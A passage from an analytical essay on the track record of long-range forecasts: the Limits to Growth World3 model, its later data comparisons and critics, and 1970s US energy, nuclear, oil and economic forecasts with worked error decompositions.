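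The restraining loops act late. A pollutant can take decades to harm anyone, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples begin to have only two children, because so many of its members are young. Population and industry can therefore grow beyond what the planet can support before anything stops them. Meadows and colleagues call this overshoot. In most of their runs it leads to collapse, a steep fall in industrial output and then in population, though not extinction.

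*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), by Graham Turner, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the numbers behind World3's resource loop. The model assigns 5 per cent of industrial capital to extracting resources until nearly half the original stock has gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the stock is left. Too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, so industry shrinks. The farms and hospitals that rely on industry decline with it, and population falls last.

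### What the runs assumed

Meadows and colleagues ran the model a dozen times with different assumptions. Later comparisons with data mostly use four of these runs.

| Run | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No great change in values or in how the economy works | Resources become too costly, industry collapses and population follows |
| Doubled resources | As above, with twice the resources | Industry grows for longer, and pollution then raises the death rate sharply |
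| Comprehensive technology | Ample resources, recycling, pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter, doubled crop yields, perfect birth control | Growth still ends before 2100, through soil erosion, depletion and pollution together |
| Stabilized world | Similar technology, two-child families, and industrial output per head held near its 1975 level | No collapse by 2100 |

In the stabilized run, people also spend more of their income on services, and farmers do more to preserve the soil. These policies start in 1975. When Meadows and colleagues delayed them until 2000, population and pollution rose much higher and resources were severely depleted.

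The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* is a conditional forecast that, if nothing important changed, growth "will certainly stop within the next century", meaning by about 2072. The book does not commit to an earlier date, and its graphs have no vertical scales and a deliberately vague time axis. Readers have since disagreed about when industrial output peaks in the standard run. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) puts the peak in 2010, while an article on the website Resilience has output starting to fall in the mid-2020s.

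Meadows and colleagues also said the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because nobody knows how people would behave in a collapse. They therefore had the least confidence in the steep declines that made the book famous.

### The claim that it predicted collapse by 2000

According to Turner, the world economy is still growing in 2000 in all of the book's scenarios. Many people wrongly believe that the book predicted the end of civilisation, or at least of oil and metals, by that year.

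Turner traces the mistake to a 1972 review in the *New York Times* by three reviewers, who wrote that the world's reserves of vital materials run out within 40 years in the book. Later writers repeated versions of the claim in textbooks, and in 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme said the book had forecast collapse by 2000. Some critics quoted one column of a table of mineral reserves, in which gold lasts nine years, tin 15 and oil 20, and ignored the next column, which assumes five times the reserves.

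The defence is not quite complete. Meadows and colleagues described the shorter figures as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if use kept growing at the current rate, so careless readers had some excuse for misreading them. They also repeated a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by 2000 even at higher prices. This dated warning was wrong, as all three were cheap in 2000.

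### How long would the copper last?

The table rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a country, or the world, uses *u* tonnes of a metal a year and has reserves of *s* × *u* tonnes, enough for *s* years at that rate. If use grows continuously at a rate *r*, the total used after *t* years is

*u*(e^(*rt*) − 1) / *r*.

The reserves run out when this equals *s* × *u*. Solving for *t* gives

years left = ln(*r* × *s* + 1) / *r*.

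For copper, the book gives reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the current rate of use, and a growth rate in use of 4.6 per cent a year. The reserve and growth figures came from the US Bureau of Mines. Then *r* × *s* is 0.046 × 36, or 1.656. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.977, and dividing by 0.046 gives 21 years. With five times the reserves, *s* is 180 and the answer is 48 years. Counted from 1970, copper would run out in 1991 or 2018.

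The arithmetic is correct. Five times as much copper lasts only a little more than twice as long, because industry is much larger by the time it uses most of the extra copper. The same formula shows why extra resources help so little in World3. The standard run starts in 1970 with enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows at 4 per cent a year, they last 60 years, and doubling them adds only another 16.

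But reserves are only the copper that companies have already found and could extract at a profit with current methods. When the price rises, poorer ore becomes worth mining and joins the reserves without anyone finding anything new. Better methods also add to reserves, as when miners learned to dissolve copper out of low-grade ore that they had once thrown away. And a company has little reason to pay for exploration if it already has enough ore for several decades, so reserves of 30 or 40 years often reflect how far ahead mining companies plan.

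Mines have produced roughly 700 million tonnes of copper since 1970, more than twice that year's reserves, and known reserves are now close to a billion tonnes. Together these are more than five times the 1970 figure. The column that critics ignored was therefore a much better guess about reserves, but its date was still too early because use grew by only about 2.5 per cent a year.

The error can be split the same way as the cost of desalination in the first section. With the original reserves and growth of 2.5 per cent, the formula gives 26 years instead of 21. With fivefold reserves and the original growth rate, it gives 48, and with both changes it gives 68. Of the 47 extra years, slower growth alone accounts for 5, larger reserves alone for 27, and their interaction for the other 15. The figure of 68 years is not a forecast, because companies are still adding to reserves.

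Meadows and colleagues knew the formula was crude. They built a separate model of a metal like chromium, in which the price rises as the ore gets poorer, miners improve their methods and manufacturers switch to substitutes. In this model the metal lasted 125 years, compared with 95 under the formula and about 400 if use stayed constant. Doubling the reserves added 20 years. Their model allowed for a response to scarcity, but a much weaker one than the copper industry has managed so far.

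### Turner's comparison with data to 2000

World3's builders had adjusted the model to fit history up to 1970, so Turner compared three of its runs with data from 1970 to 2000. He measured how far each curve was from the data in 2000, how much its slope differed, and the typical error over the whole period as a percentage of the average observed value. The standard run did best, with a typical error below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate.

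| Quantity | Data Turner used | Standard run in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | United Nations totals | Close |
| Food per head | Food energy supplied | Within about 5% |
| Industrial output per head | UN production index | Within 15% |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | About 15% off |
| Services per head | Electricity use and literacy | Close to electricity, well above literacy |
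| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels | About 5% below the lower of two estimates |

The other two runs fitted the data worse. In the technology run, services per head were 35 per cent too high compared with electricity data and 80 per cent too high compared with literacy data. In the stabilized run, population was about 25 per cent too low.

Some of the data were only loosely related to the model's quantities. Turner used carbon dioxide to represent pollution because it was the only pollutant with a long, reliable global record. He subtracted 300 parts per million, his round figure for 1900, and found that the remainder had grown 2.7-fold in 30 years. The level in 1900 was nearer 296, which would make the growth 2.5-fold. In the model's standard run, pollution more than tripled.

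For resources, Turner assumed that metals would never run short and counted only fuels. His estimate of the share of the original stock left in 2000 ranged from 76 to 91 per cent, depending heavily on how much coal he thought people would be willing to burn. That range is wide enough to be consistent with very different futures.

The standard run projected population well because two errors nearly cancelled. Birth rates and death rates both fell faster than in the run. The model still did better than extending the 1970 growth rate of about 2.1 per cent a year, which would have given a population of 6.9 billion in 2000. The actual figure was 6.1 billion.

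Turner repeated the comparison with forty years of data in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014). He again found the book's forecasts accurate and expected collapse to begin soon if the world kept following them.

### Herrington's comparison with data to 2019

By the late 2010s, a different run matched the data best. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a master's thesis at Harvard, compared ten quantities with four runs of a newer version of the model. Branderhorst, who now publishes as Gaya Herrington, turned the thesis into a journal article in 2021. She counted how often each run was the closest match, crediting every run that tied. The technology run scored seven, the doubled-resources run six, the standard run four and the stabilized run three. For two quantities, no run was close enough to count.

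Herrington did not treat the count of seven against six as decisive. The technology and doubled-resources runs barely differ before 2020, so the data could not separate them, even though the technology run ends in a moderate decline and the doubled-resources run in a steep one. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington's summary for general readers, concludes that economic growth will probably halt within two decades but that a collapse may not follow.

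The standard run seems to have lost its lead mainly because its growth ended too early. Her figures imply that industrial output per head in that run had stopped growing, or had begun to fall, while actual output was still rising. The mismatch was worse for food per head, which was already falling in all four runs, while the actual supply was rising and was higher than in any of them.

Herrington called the overall match a testament to World3's accuracy and wrote in the summary that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately for several decades. But her main comparison tested a later version of the model, not the 1972 forecast. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes this version as recalibrated in 1992, with two quantities added in 2004. Its makers had seen two decades of data from after the original book, so it had been forecasting for less than thirty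 years.

### What a good fit proves

Turner argues that the match partly validates the model, because its parts are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one would cause errors in the others. This is a reasonable argument, but the population result counts against it, because the total looked right even though the model had both births and deaths wrong.

A more basic problem is that a model without any limits to growth could have matched the same data, because the part of World3 that produces the collapse had hardly started to operate by 2000. World3 does not divert much capital to mining until about half the resources have gone, and Turner estimated that at least three-quarters were left in 2000. In the model, average life expectancy falls by 10 per cent when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level, and by 2000 pollution had reached about three times that level.

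So the comparisons up to 2000 mostly test whether Meadows and colleagues chose sensible growth rates. They did, which was an achievement in 1972, when many people expected much faster growth or an early catastrophe. But these comparisons are weak evidence about what happens when growth reaches a limit.

A rerun with the real inputs leaves the model's settings unchanged, but in a refit researchers adjust those settings until the model's curves match the data. With enough settings to adjust, a close match is guaranteed, so only later data can test the refitted model.

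Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, fitted the model to the years 1995 to 2012. According to Branderhorst's summary, the fit implied that society had invested more in pollution control, food production and services than it does in the doubled-resources run. Such a refit is useful for identifying which assumptions history has contradicted, but it does not show whether the new settings forecast better than the old ones.

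### The downturn due from 2024

The most recent refit makes a forecast that people can already check. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024; first published online in 2023) automatically adjusted the model's settings to match recent data. The biggest changes were to how long industrial equipment lasts, how long pollution takes to do harm, and how quickly towns and industry take over land. Most of the peaks became higher and moved a few years later, but the simulation still ended in collapse, much as in the standard run. The downturn comes between about 2024 and 2030, depending on the quantity.

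Berndt Warm, who accepts the model's general message, reran this version with the same settings and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025 at the latest. He acknowledges that it did not. Vehicle production, his stand-in for industry as a whole, peaked in 2017 and again in 2025.

The world economy grew by a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, and manufacturing also grew. Warm found no fall in cereal or meat production up to 2023, and the 2025 cereal harvest was the largest on record, at about 3 billion tonnes. World population is still growing by around 70 million a year. The industrial slump, the earliest and clearest part of the forecast, did not begin on time, although full figures for 2026 are not yet available and a downturn could still begin before 2030.

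Warm says the pandemic distorted the data that Nebel and colleagues used. He therefore raised the initial stock of fossil fuels from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, the value that best matched vehicle production, which moved the peak to roughly the present. He also tried other values but could not tell which was best, because they cannot be told apart using vehicle production until about 2028.

His explanation may be right, since output did fall sharply in 2020 and took time to recover. But the adjustment is worrying for anyone who wants to test the model, because a fifth more fuel is well within the uncertainty of any estimate and is enough to postpone the collapse by a few years. Turner's best match was a run that turns down early, and Herrington's were two that turn down later. Nebel and colleagues then moved the peaks later again, and Warm has moved them later still. The dates in Japan's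 cancer forecasts slipped in the same way. Each postponement makes the earlier good fits less impressive, though even a series of them does not prove that the event will never happen.

Warm adds that the model does not represent renewable energy separately. This omission matters more every year, because solar and wind power can replace fuels in some uses without drawing on the resource stock that World3 treats as fixed.

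### The critics' strongest case

The best-known reply to the book was *Models of Doom* (1973), in which Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman and their colleagues at the University of Sussex argued that the computer had added nothing to its programmers' assumptions. One chapter was titled "Malthus with a Computer", after the English economist who warned in 1798 that population would outrun food.

The Sussex group's strongest criticism was of how the model treats technological improvement. In the book's technology runs, most improvements happen only once. In 1975, for example, industry cuts its need for fresh resources by three quarters and then makes no further progress. The Sussex group instead let discovery, recycling and pollution control improve by one or two per cent every year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

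The reserves formula shows the difference between a single cut in material use and steady improvement. If use grows at 4 per cent a year, a stock that would last 250 years at the current rate lasts 60. A single cut in use to a quarter extends this to 93 years. If industry instead needs 2 per cent less material per unit of output each year, use grows at only 2 per cent and the stock lasts 90 years. With a yearly improvement of 4 per cent, use stops growing and the stock lasts 250 years. With a little more than 4.4 per cent, use shrinks fast enough that the stock never runs out. The disagreement is about whether improvement can keep pace with growth, and for how long.

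In his 1973 paper "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", the economist William Nordhaus criticized the earlier model by Jay Forrester from which World3 grew. He complained that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against actual data, and showed that modest changes in the assumptions about population, technology and substitution greatly changed its results. In 1992 he examined the sequel to *The Limits to Growth* and estimated that scarce land and resources would slow economic growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which technical progress would easily outweigh.

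Other economists, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, objected that World3 had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it or find a substitute long before it runs out.

### The defenders' replies

Forrester answered that Nordhaus had judged relationships in isolation, when the model's behaviour depends on all of them together. Part of Nordhaus's criticism also does not apply to World3, in which birth rates fall as people get richer. On the missing data, Meadows and colleagues argued more broadly that the model's structure determines its behaviour much more than the exact numbers do. They varied the uncertain numbers and usually still got overshoot. This argument answers a complaint about any one number, but not the Sussex group's criticism, because the group's yearly improvements changed the structure.

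Defenders point out that improving technology has costs. In the book's example, a sugar factory would pay 100 times as much to remove all of its organic waste from the water as to remove 30 per cent. In the later versions of the model, technology responds to problems as they arise, but the technology run still ends in decline because the cost becomes too large. Turner adds that the world economy has needed less and less carbon for each unit of output for well over a century, yet emissions have grown because the economy grew faster.

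Branderhorst replies to the argument about prices that governments have not made people pay for pollution and still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. This is a good answer on pollution, because nobody owns the air and so no market price rises when it gets dirtier. But it doesn't work well for metals, because the owner of a copper mine can charge more when copper is scarce, whatever the government does.

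The record so far supports the critics on metals and the defenders on carbon dioxide. Copper reserves grew faster than people used them up, while carbon dioxide kept accumulating. The most plausible version of the book's argument today is that pollution, not a shortage of resources, will end growth. Jorgen Randers, one of the original authors, adopted this view in 2000 after conceding that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

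### A second report, by region

The Club of Rome responded to a common complaint that its model treated the world as a single place by presenting another model. In *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974), Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel divided the world into ten regions. They expected regions to face different crises at different times rather than a single global collapse, with South Asia in the greatest danger. In one scenario, South Asia's population outgrew its food supply, and deaths, mainly of children, rose steeply from the 1980s.

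A regional forecast is easier to test, and this scenario did not come about. South Asian farmers raised their yields faster than the population grew, birth rates fell, and India became the world's largest exporter of rice. Child mortality in the region has dropped by more than three-quarters since the book appeared. Mesarovic and Pestel offered the scenario as a warning about what would happen without new policies, so it failed partly because new policies were adopted. But they also gave too little weight to new seed and fertiliser technology, much of which was already spreading in 1974.

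### Where the errors came from

World3's largest error so far concerns resources, and it belongs partly to each of the main classes of error. Meadows and colleagues underestimated how well miners would find and process poor ores, which is a technical error. Demand for metals also grew more slowly than they expected, because the world economy slowed after the oil shocks of the 1970s, a background shift, and because manufacturers found substitutes, such as glass fibre for copper telephone cables. Both errors rested on the core assumption that resources should be represented as a fixed stock. That assumption may yet prove correct over a century or two, but it was a bad guide to most metals for the thirty years after 1970.

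The standard run was wrong about pollution mainly because it assumed no major change in policy. Most governments banned DDT from farming, every country eventually took lead out of petrol for cars, and a 1987 treaty led countries to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Engineers had to develop some of the replacements, but the decisive step was usually a law. Meadows and colleagues had described strict pollution control in other runs and hoped that governments would adopt it, and their warnings may have helped. The major exception is carbon dioxide, for which the standard run was not far off.

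Birth rates fell faster than in the standard run, also mostly because of a background shift. The section on population forecasts covers the reasons. The later versions of the model overcorrected and projected too few births. Branderhorst found that by the late 2010s the actual birth rate was higher than in any of the four runs.

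## Energy and economic forecasts after the oil shocks

In October 1973, Arab oil exporters cut production and stopped selling oil to the United States, and within months the world price had roughly quadrupled. The Iranian revolution led to a second shock in 1979. Growth in most rich countries slowed after 1973 and never returned to its earlier pace. Energy forecasters had assumed none of this. Their errors are easier to trace than World3's because energy use is economic output multiplied by the energy used per unit of output.

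### American energy use in 2000

The United States used 99 quads of energy in 2000. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or the energy in about 170 million barrels of oil. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared that figure with dozens of forecasts from the 1970s that the US Department of Energy had collected, and found it at the very bottom of their range.

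*Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is a similar collection made at the time. Its 14 forecasts that assumed past growth would continue average 192 quads of energy use in 2000. Forecasts that assumed high prices and serious conservation mostly fall between 120 and 140 quads, and Lane thought these more likely. Even the lower end of that range was a fifth above actual use.

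| Forecast | Made in | Quads in 2000 | Excess over actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future (RFF), medium projection | 1963 | 134 | 35% |
| National Petroleum Council | 1972 | 200 | 102% |
| US Department of the Interior, Dupree and West | 1972 | 192 | 94% |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 163 | 65% |
| Ford Foundation, historical growth | 1974 | 185 | 87% |
| Ford Foundation, technical fix | 1974 | 118 | 19% |
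| Ford Foundation, zero energy growth | 1974 | 100 | 1% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 159 | 61% |
| Ford Foundation, Landsberg's group | 1979 | 120 | 21% |
| RFF, Schurr's group | 1979 | 114 | 15% |

The three Ford Foundation figures from 1974 are scenarios, and the zero-growth one was almost exactly right. Lane described it as "a real break with our accustomed way of living" and left it out of his average. But Americans bought bigger houses and drove much further, and the economy more than doubled between 1974 and 2000.

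The physicist Amory Lovins also came very close on total energy use with the "soft energy path" he proposed in 1976, but he was wrong about most of what produced that total. Craig and colleagues point out that energy use was falling by 2000 in his scenario, while actual use was rising by 1.7 per cent a year. His scenario also had renewable sources supplying 26 per cent of energy, but they supplied about 7 per cent.

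RFF, a research institute in Washington, was similarly lucky. Its 1963 forecast of energy use in 1980 was about right because use grew faster than expected before the embargo and more slowly afterwards. By 2000 these errors no longer offset each other, and its forecast was off.

### How much came from slower growth?

Write *E* for energy use, *Y* for economic output and *I* for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. Then *E* = *Y* × *I*, and for a forecast *f* and an actual outcome *a*,

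ln(*E*f / *E*a) = ln(*Y*f / *Y*a) + ln(*I*f / *I*a).

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so there is no interaction left to divide up, as there was in the desalination example.

The forecast from the National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advises the US government, is a good test because Lane reports its assumptions. The Council expected the economy to grow by 4.2 per cent a year to 1985 and the real cost of energy to stay the same. Lane gives no growth rate after 1985, so the calculation for 2000 assumes the Council would have kept the same rate.

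| | Forecast for 1985 | Forecast for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, forecast and actual (quads) | 125 and 76.5 | 200 and 99 |
| Growth in output from 1970, forecast and actual | 1.85-fold and 1.61-fold | 3.44-fold and 2.65-fold |
| Total error, in logs | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| From slower economic growth | 0.14 (29%) | 0.26 (37%) |
| From lower energy intensity | 0.35 (71%) | 0.44 (63%) |

Slower growth therefore explains about a third of the error, and less if the Council expected growth to slow after 1985. If it expected 3.5 per cent a year from then on, slower growth explains just under a quarter of the error for 2000.

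The rest of the error comes from energy intensity. The Council expected it to stay level until 1985, but it fell by 30 per cent. Higher prices were one reason. In March 1974 the Council cut its forecast for 1985 from 125 quads to 114, assuming that real energy prices would double between 1970 and 1985 and that population would grow slightly more slowly. Consumer prices for energy did roughly double in real terms, but the revision removes only 18 per cent of the original error. That leaves more than half of it unexplained by either slower growth or the expected effect of prices.

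This remainder must include a stronger response to prices than the Council expected, along with fuel standards for cars, better equipment and a shift away from heavy industry. These causes are hard to separate further. Changes in prices and laws are background shifts, while underestimating how much energy engineers could save is a technical error, though in the opposite direction from most of the technical errors in the RAND survey.

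Another forecast, made in 1979 by the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson, overestimated consumption in 2000 by more than 60 per cent, even though the prices it assumed for oil and electricity were about right. According to Craig and colleagues, later researchers found that models of this type give the correct consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones, and they blamed the models' treatment of technical change. The path of prices probably mattered too, because people who added insulation when oil was very expensive in the early 1980s kept it after oil became cheap again.

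### A good total with bad parts

The best-known defence of the energy forecasters is *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (Joskow 2003). Joskow, an MIT economist, reviewed the two 1979 studies led by Sam Schurr and Hans Landsberg and thought they had stood the test of time "quite well". He was writing for a collection in honour of Schurr and Landsberg, but he acknowledged the studies' errors.

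Schurr's group correctly assumed economic growth of 3.2 per cent a year, so by the method above its 15 per cent error came entirely from energy intensity. The error is larger as a share of the change that the forecasters had to predict. The two studies expected energy use to grow by 40 to 45 quads from 1976 to 2000, but it grew by 25.

The parts were much worse than the total.

| Use of energy in 2000 | Schurr's group (quads) | Actual (quads) |
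|---|---|---|
| Homes | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Commerce | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Industry | 47.4 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 114 | 99 |

The absolute errors in the five rows add up to 37 quads, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, leaving a net error of 15 quads. Some of the gap in transport arises because the two sets of figures count different things.

Two of the forecasters' errors had little to do with whether a technology worked. They expected manufacturing to grow a fifth faster than the economy, but its share of output fell from 22.5 to 15.8 per cent. They also expected the total distance Americans drove to rise by 38 per cent by 2000. It rose by about 150 per cent, and many drivers switched to sport utility vehicles, which the law allowed to use more fuel than cars.

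Errors also offset each other in later official forecasts. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, examined projections that the US Energy Information Administration had published since 1982. Projections of total energy use 10 to 13 years ahead were off by only about 4 per cent on average. Projections of economic output ten years or more ahead were more than 15 per cent too high, but those of energy intensity were too low by about as much, so correcting only one of these errors would have made the total less accurate. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, which covers 1982 to 2003, reports that errors also offset each other across homes, commerce, industry and transport.

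A planner deciding how many power stations to build could have used the forecast totals, but an oil refiner or a carmaker needed the breakdown.

### Nuclear power: 850 gigawatts or 98

The largest errors were in forecasts of nuclear power. The United States had 98 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2000, and a large reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW.

| Forecast of US nuclear capacity in 2000 | Made in | GW |
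|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, low case | 1974 | 850 |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, low case | 1975 | 625 |
| Lane's consensus | 1976 | 700 |
| General Accounting Office, on earlier government expectations | 1979 | 340 |
| Actual | | 98 |

The figures for 1974 and 1975 come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up. The Energy Research and Development Administration then took over its research and forecasting.

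The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission counted 44 reactors licensed to operate in March 1974, 54 being built and 109 on order, with a combined capacity of 198 GW. Even its lowest forecast therefore required another 650 GW from reactors that nobody had yet ordered. A reactor started in 1974 took about nine years to complete, so utilities would have had to order about 35 a year until the early 1990s, close to the record set in 1973.

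Reactor orders had already collapsed by the time Lane's report came out. In 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people remember as the end of the American nuclear boom, happened later, in March 1979.

Slower growth in demand was the most important early cause of reactor cancellations. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every decade, but growth then slowed to a few per cent. Utilities that no longer needed new power stations had reason to cancel reactors however well they worked, and they cancelled coal-fired stations as well.

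Lane's forecast gives a rough measure of how much slower growth in demand mattered. He expected 700 GW of nuclear capacity, half of an implied total of 1,400 GW. The actual total was about 812 GW, of which 12 per cent was nuclear. Measured in logarithms, the smaller total explains 28 per cent of his error and the smaller nuclear share explains the other 72 per cent. This understates the effect of demand, because slower growth reduces the construction of new plants but leaves existing ones in place. If one counts only capacity added after 1975, slower growth explains more than 40 per cent of the error.

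Nuclear power's share was low mainly because reactors cost so much to build. Joskow describes the reactors that utilities completed after 1979 as wildly over budget. Construction costs had already tripled between plants started in 1967 and those started in 1973, but costs for large coal plants had tripled too, so nuclear technology cannot have been the only problem.

High interest rates and long delays made each other worse. If a utility spends money evenly over *T* years and borrows it all at an interest rate *r*, interest multiplies the final cost by

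(e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*).

At 6 per cent over five years of construction, interest adds 17 per cent to the cost. Doubling either the interest rate or the building time raises this to 37 per cent, and doubling both raises it to 93 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but American utilities went through a change of about this size between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Part of the increase in interest rates only made up for inflation, so the real burden grew less than the formula suggests.

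The effects of regulation and public opposition are harder to estimate. After Three Mile Island, regulators required changes to plants already under construction, and the resulting delays added to interest costs. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham reactor but never ran it commercially because local and state officials would not take part in evacuation planning. In a 1979 report, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, estimated that capacity would reach 152 GW if the government issued no more construction permits but utilities finished every plant that already had one. Actual capacity in 2000 was 98 GW, so the utilities' own decisions reduced it at least as much as a ban on new reactors would have. Officials had expected 340 GW. About three-quarters of the shortfall consists of plants that never got a permit, and most of the rest consists of permitted plants that utilities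 abandoned.

Reactors performed better than expected once they were running. Lane assumed they would produce 70 per cent of their maximum output, and by 2001 they were producing 89 per cent. The technical error was in estimating how much reactors would cost and how long they would take to build. Later, nuclear power also lost ground to gas turbines, which neither of the 1979 studies predicted would matter for electricity. Almost all of the 150 GW of generating capacity that American companies built in the five years to 2003 burned gas.

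Open Philanthropy quotes a 1967 forecast by Kahn and Wiener that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. They must have meant nuclear power, because total capacity was already far above 3,700 megawatts. The six countries that belonged to the Community in 1967 had about 91,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, or a quarter of the forecast.

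France had about 70 per cent of this. Its government reacted to the oil shock by ordering dozens of reactors of a few standard designs, originally under an American licence, for a single state-owned utility. Italy closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. The two neighbours had access to the same technology, but France ended up with 63 GW and Italy with none, so politics and the organisation of the industry must account for much of the difference. But even France built no more than it could use, and no country came close to a hundredfold increase.

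### The oil shortage that did not arrive

After 1973 many forecasters stopped assuming that energy would be cheap and began assuming that it would grow scarcer. The Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies, a group of experts from 15 countries led by Carroll Wilson of MIT, concluded in 1977 that oil supply would fail to meet demand before 2000, most probably between 1985 and 1995, even if real energy prices rose by half.

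In 1986, near the start of that period, a glut caused the price of oil to collapse. High prices had encouraged drilling outside the OPEC countries and had made consumers more careful. The Workshop's members had meant their report as "a call for action, not a cry of despair". Craig and colleagues say that reporters blurred the difference between a gap that markets could close gradually and a sudden shortage with queues for petrol. Their complaint about the coverage is reasonable, but neither the gap nor the shortage occurred.

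Price forecasts were less accurate than forecasts of quantities. O'Neill and Desai report that several models used in 1980 overestimated the 1990 oil price by a factor of two to three, although their forecasts of oil consumption were off by only about 2 per cent. The two studies Joskow reviewed predicted that energy prices would rise to as much as double their 1979 level, but prices in 2000 were about the same as in 1979.

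These errors were expensive. President Carter committed $88 billion to making synthetic fuels from coal and shale. The programme made sense only if oil prices rose sharply, and the government abandoned it when they fell.

### Why economic forecasts scored worst

Mullins found that forecasts were least accurate in economics, where fewer than one in five succeeded. The scoring method explains part of this, but her rule about timing also makes a more basic reason clear.

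If an economy is forecast to grow at a rate *g* for *T* years but grows at a rate *a* instead, it will reach the forecast level after about *T* × *g*/*a* years. Mullins allowed an event to be late by 30 per cent of the horizon, so a forecaster could overstate the growth rate by 30 per cent and still be counted as correct. The National Petroleum Council's forecast of 4.2 per cent would have passed, because it was about 27 per cent above the actual rate of 3.3 per cent.

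Growth rates changed much more elsewhere. Western Europe's economies grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 2 per cent a year over the next 25 years. In Japan, growth fell from more than 9 per cent to about 3 per cent. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend failed by any sensible standard. The growth rate of world population rarely changes so quickly, which is one reason demographers did better.

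The slowdown also hit many countries at once, so forecasters who missed it overestimated growth across all of them. Economists still disagree about why it happened. Higher oil prices are part of the explanation, but growth did not recover when oil became cheap in 1986. Western Europe and Japan had also been catching up with American technology, and they could not keep up the same pace once the gap was small.

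Some of the figures were targets rather than predictions. The economist Wassily Leontief led the UN study *The Future of the World Economy*, whose model tracks the goods that each industry buys from every other in 15 regions. In the main scenario, he set growth in poor countries high enough to roughly halve the income gap with rich countries by 2000, then calculated the investment, food and minerals this would require. The growth rate he set was nearly 7 per cent a year, but poor countries grew at about 4 per cent. Read as a prediction, the higher figure was badly wrong. However, the slower growth does not test Leontief's estimates of what the scenario would require, which may have been quite good.

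*Facing the Future*, the final report of the OECD's *Interfutures* project, has six scenarios with different growth rates and relations between countries. Despite this variety, the Soviet bloc's share of world output ended far below their range, and none of them allowed for the bloc breaking up. The scenarios differed on questions that interested OECD governments, such as free trade and relations with poor countries, and treated the Soviet economy as background.

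In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), Herman Kahn expected Japan's output per head to match or overtake America's by about 2000. At market exchange rates, Japan did overtake America, with $39,000 per head against $36,000. After adjustment for Japan's high prices, its output per head was about a quarter lower than America's. Kahn wrongly expected rapid growth to continue, but his forecast looked right at market rates because the yen more than tripled against the dollar after 1970.

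The same change in the yen made Leontief's forecast look wrong. Mullins's team judged his figure of 6.5 per cent for Japan's share of world output far too low, but Leontief's study valued everything in 1970 dollars. Japan's real growth from 1970 to 2000 was close to the world average, so at 1970 exchange rates its share would have stayed near 7 per cent. Neither score is much evidence of how well the forecaster understood the Japanese economy.

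### Ascher on core assumptions

The political scientist William Ascher compared fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded in *Forecasting* (1978) that a forecast's accuracy depends mainly on its core assumptions about the wider world. The method works out what follows from those assumptions, so a better method will hardly help if they are wrong.

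The energy forecasts mostly support this. Dupree and West extended trends, Hudson and Jorgenson used an elaborate economic model, and the 1963 RFF group built up its totals from detailed studies. All three forecasts were well above the actual figure. Craig and colleagues also describe a study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, that took several years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's main input assumptions.

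A survey of nearly 200 energy experts, also described by Craig and colleagues, suggests that such beliefs strongly affected their judgment. Experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's study an E for analytical quality, the lowest possible grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus.

But assumptions depend on methods more than Ascher's conclusion implies. In the 1970s, analysts in California asked who used electricity and for what, and noticed that nearly every house in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Demand for cooling could not keep growing as it had, so they correctly forecast a slowdown. Forecasters who extrapolated past demand had no reason to check this. Studying each use made a bad assumption easier to spot, though the forecast could still have been wrong if people had built larger houses and cooled them more.

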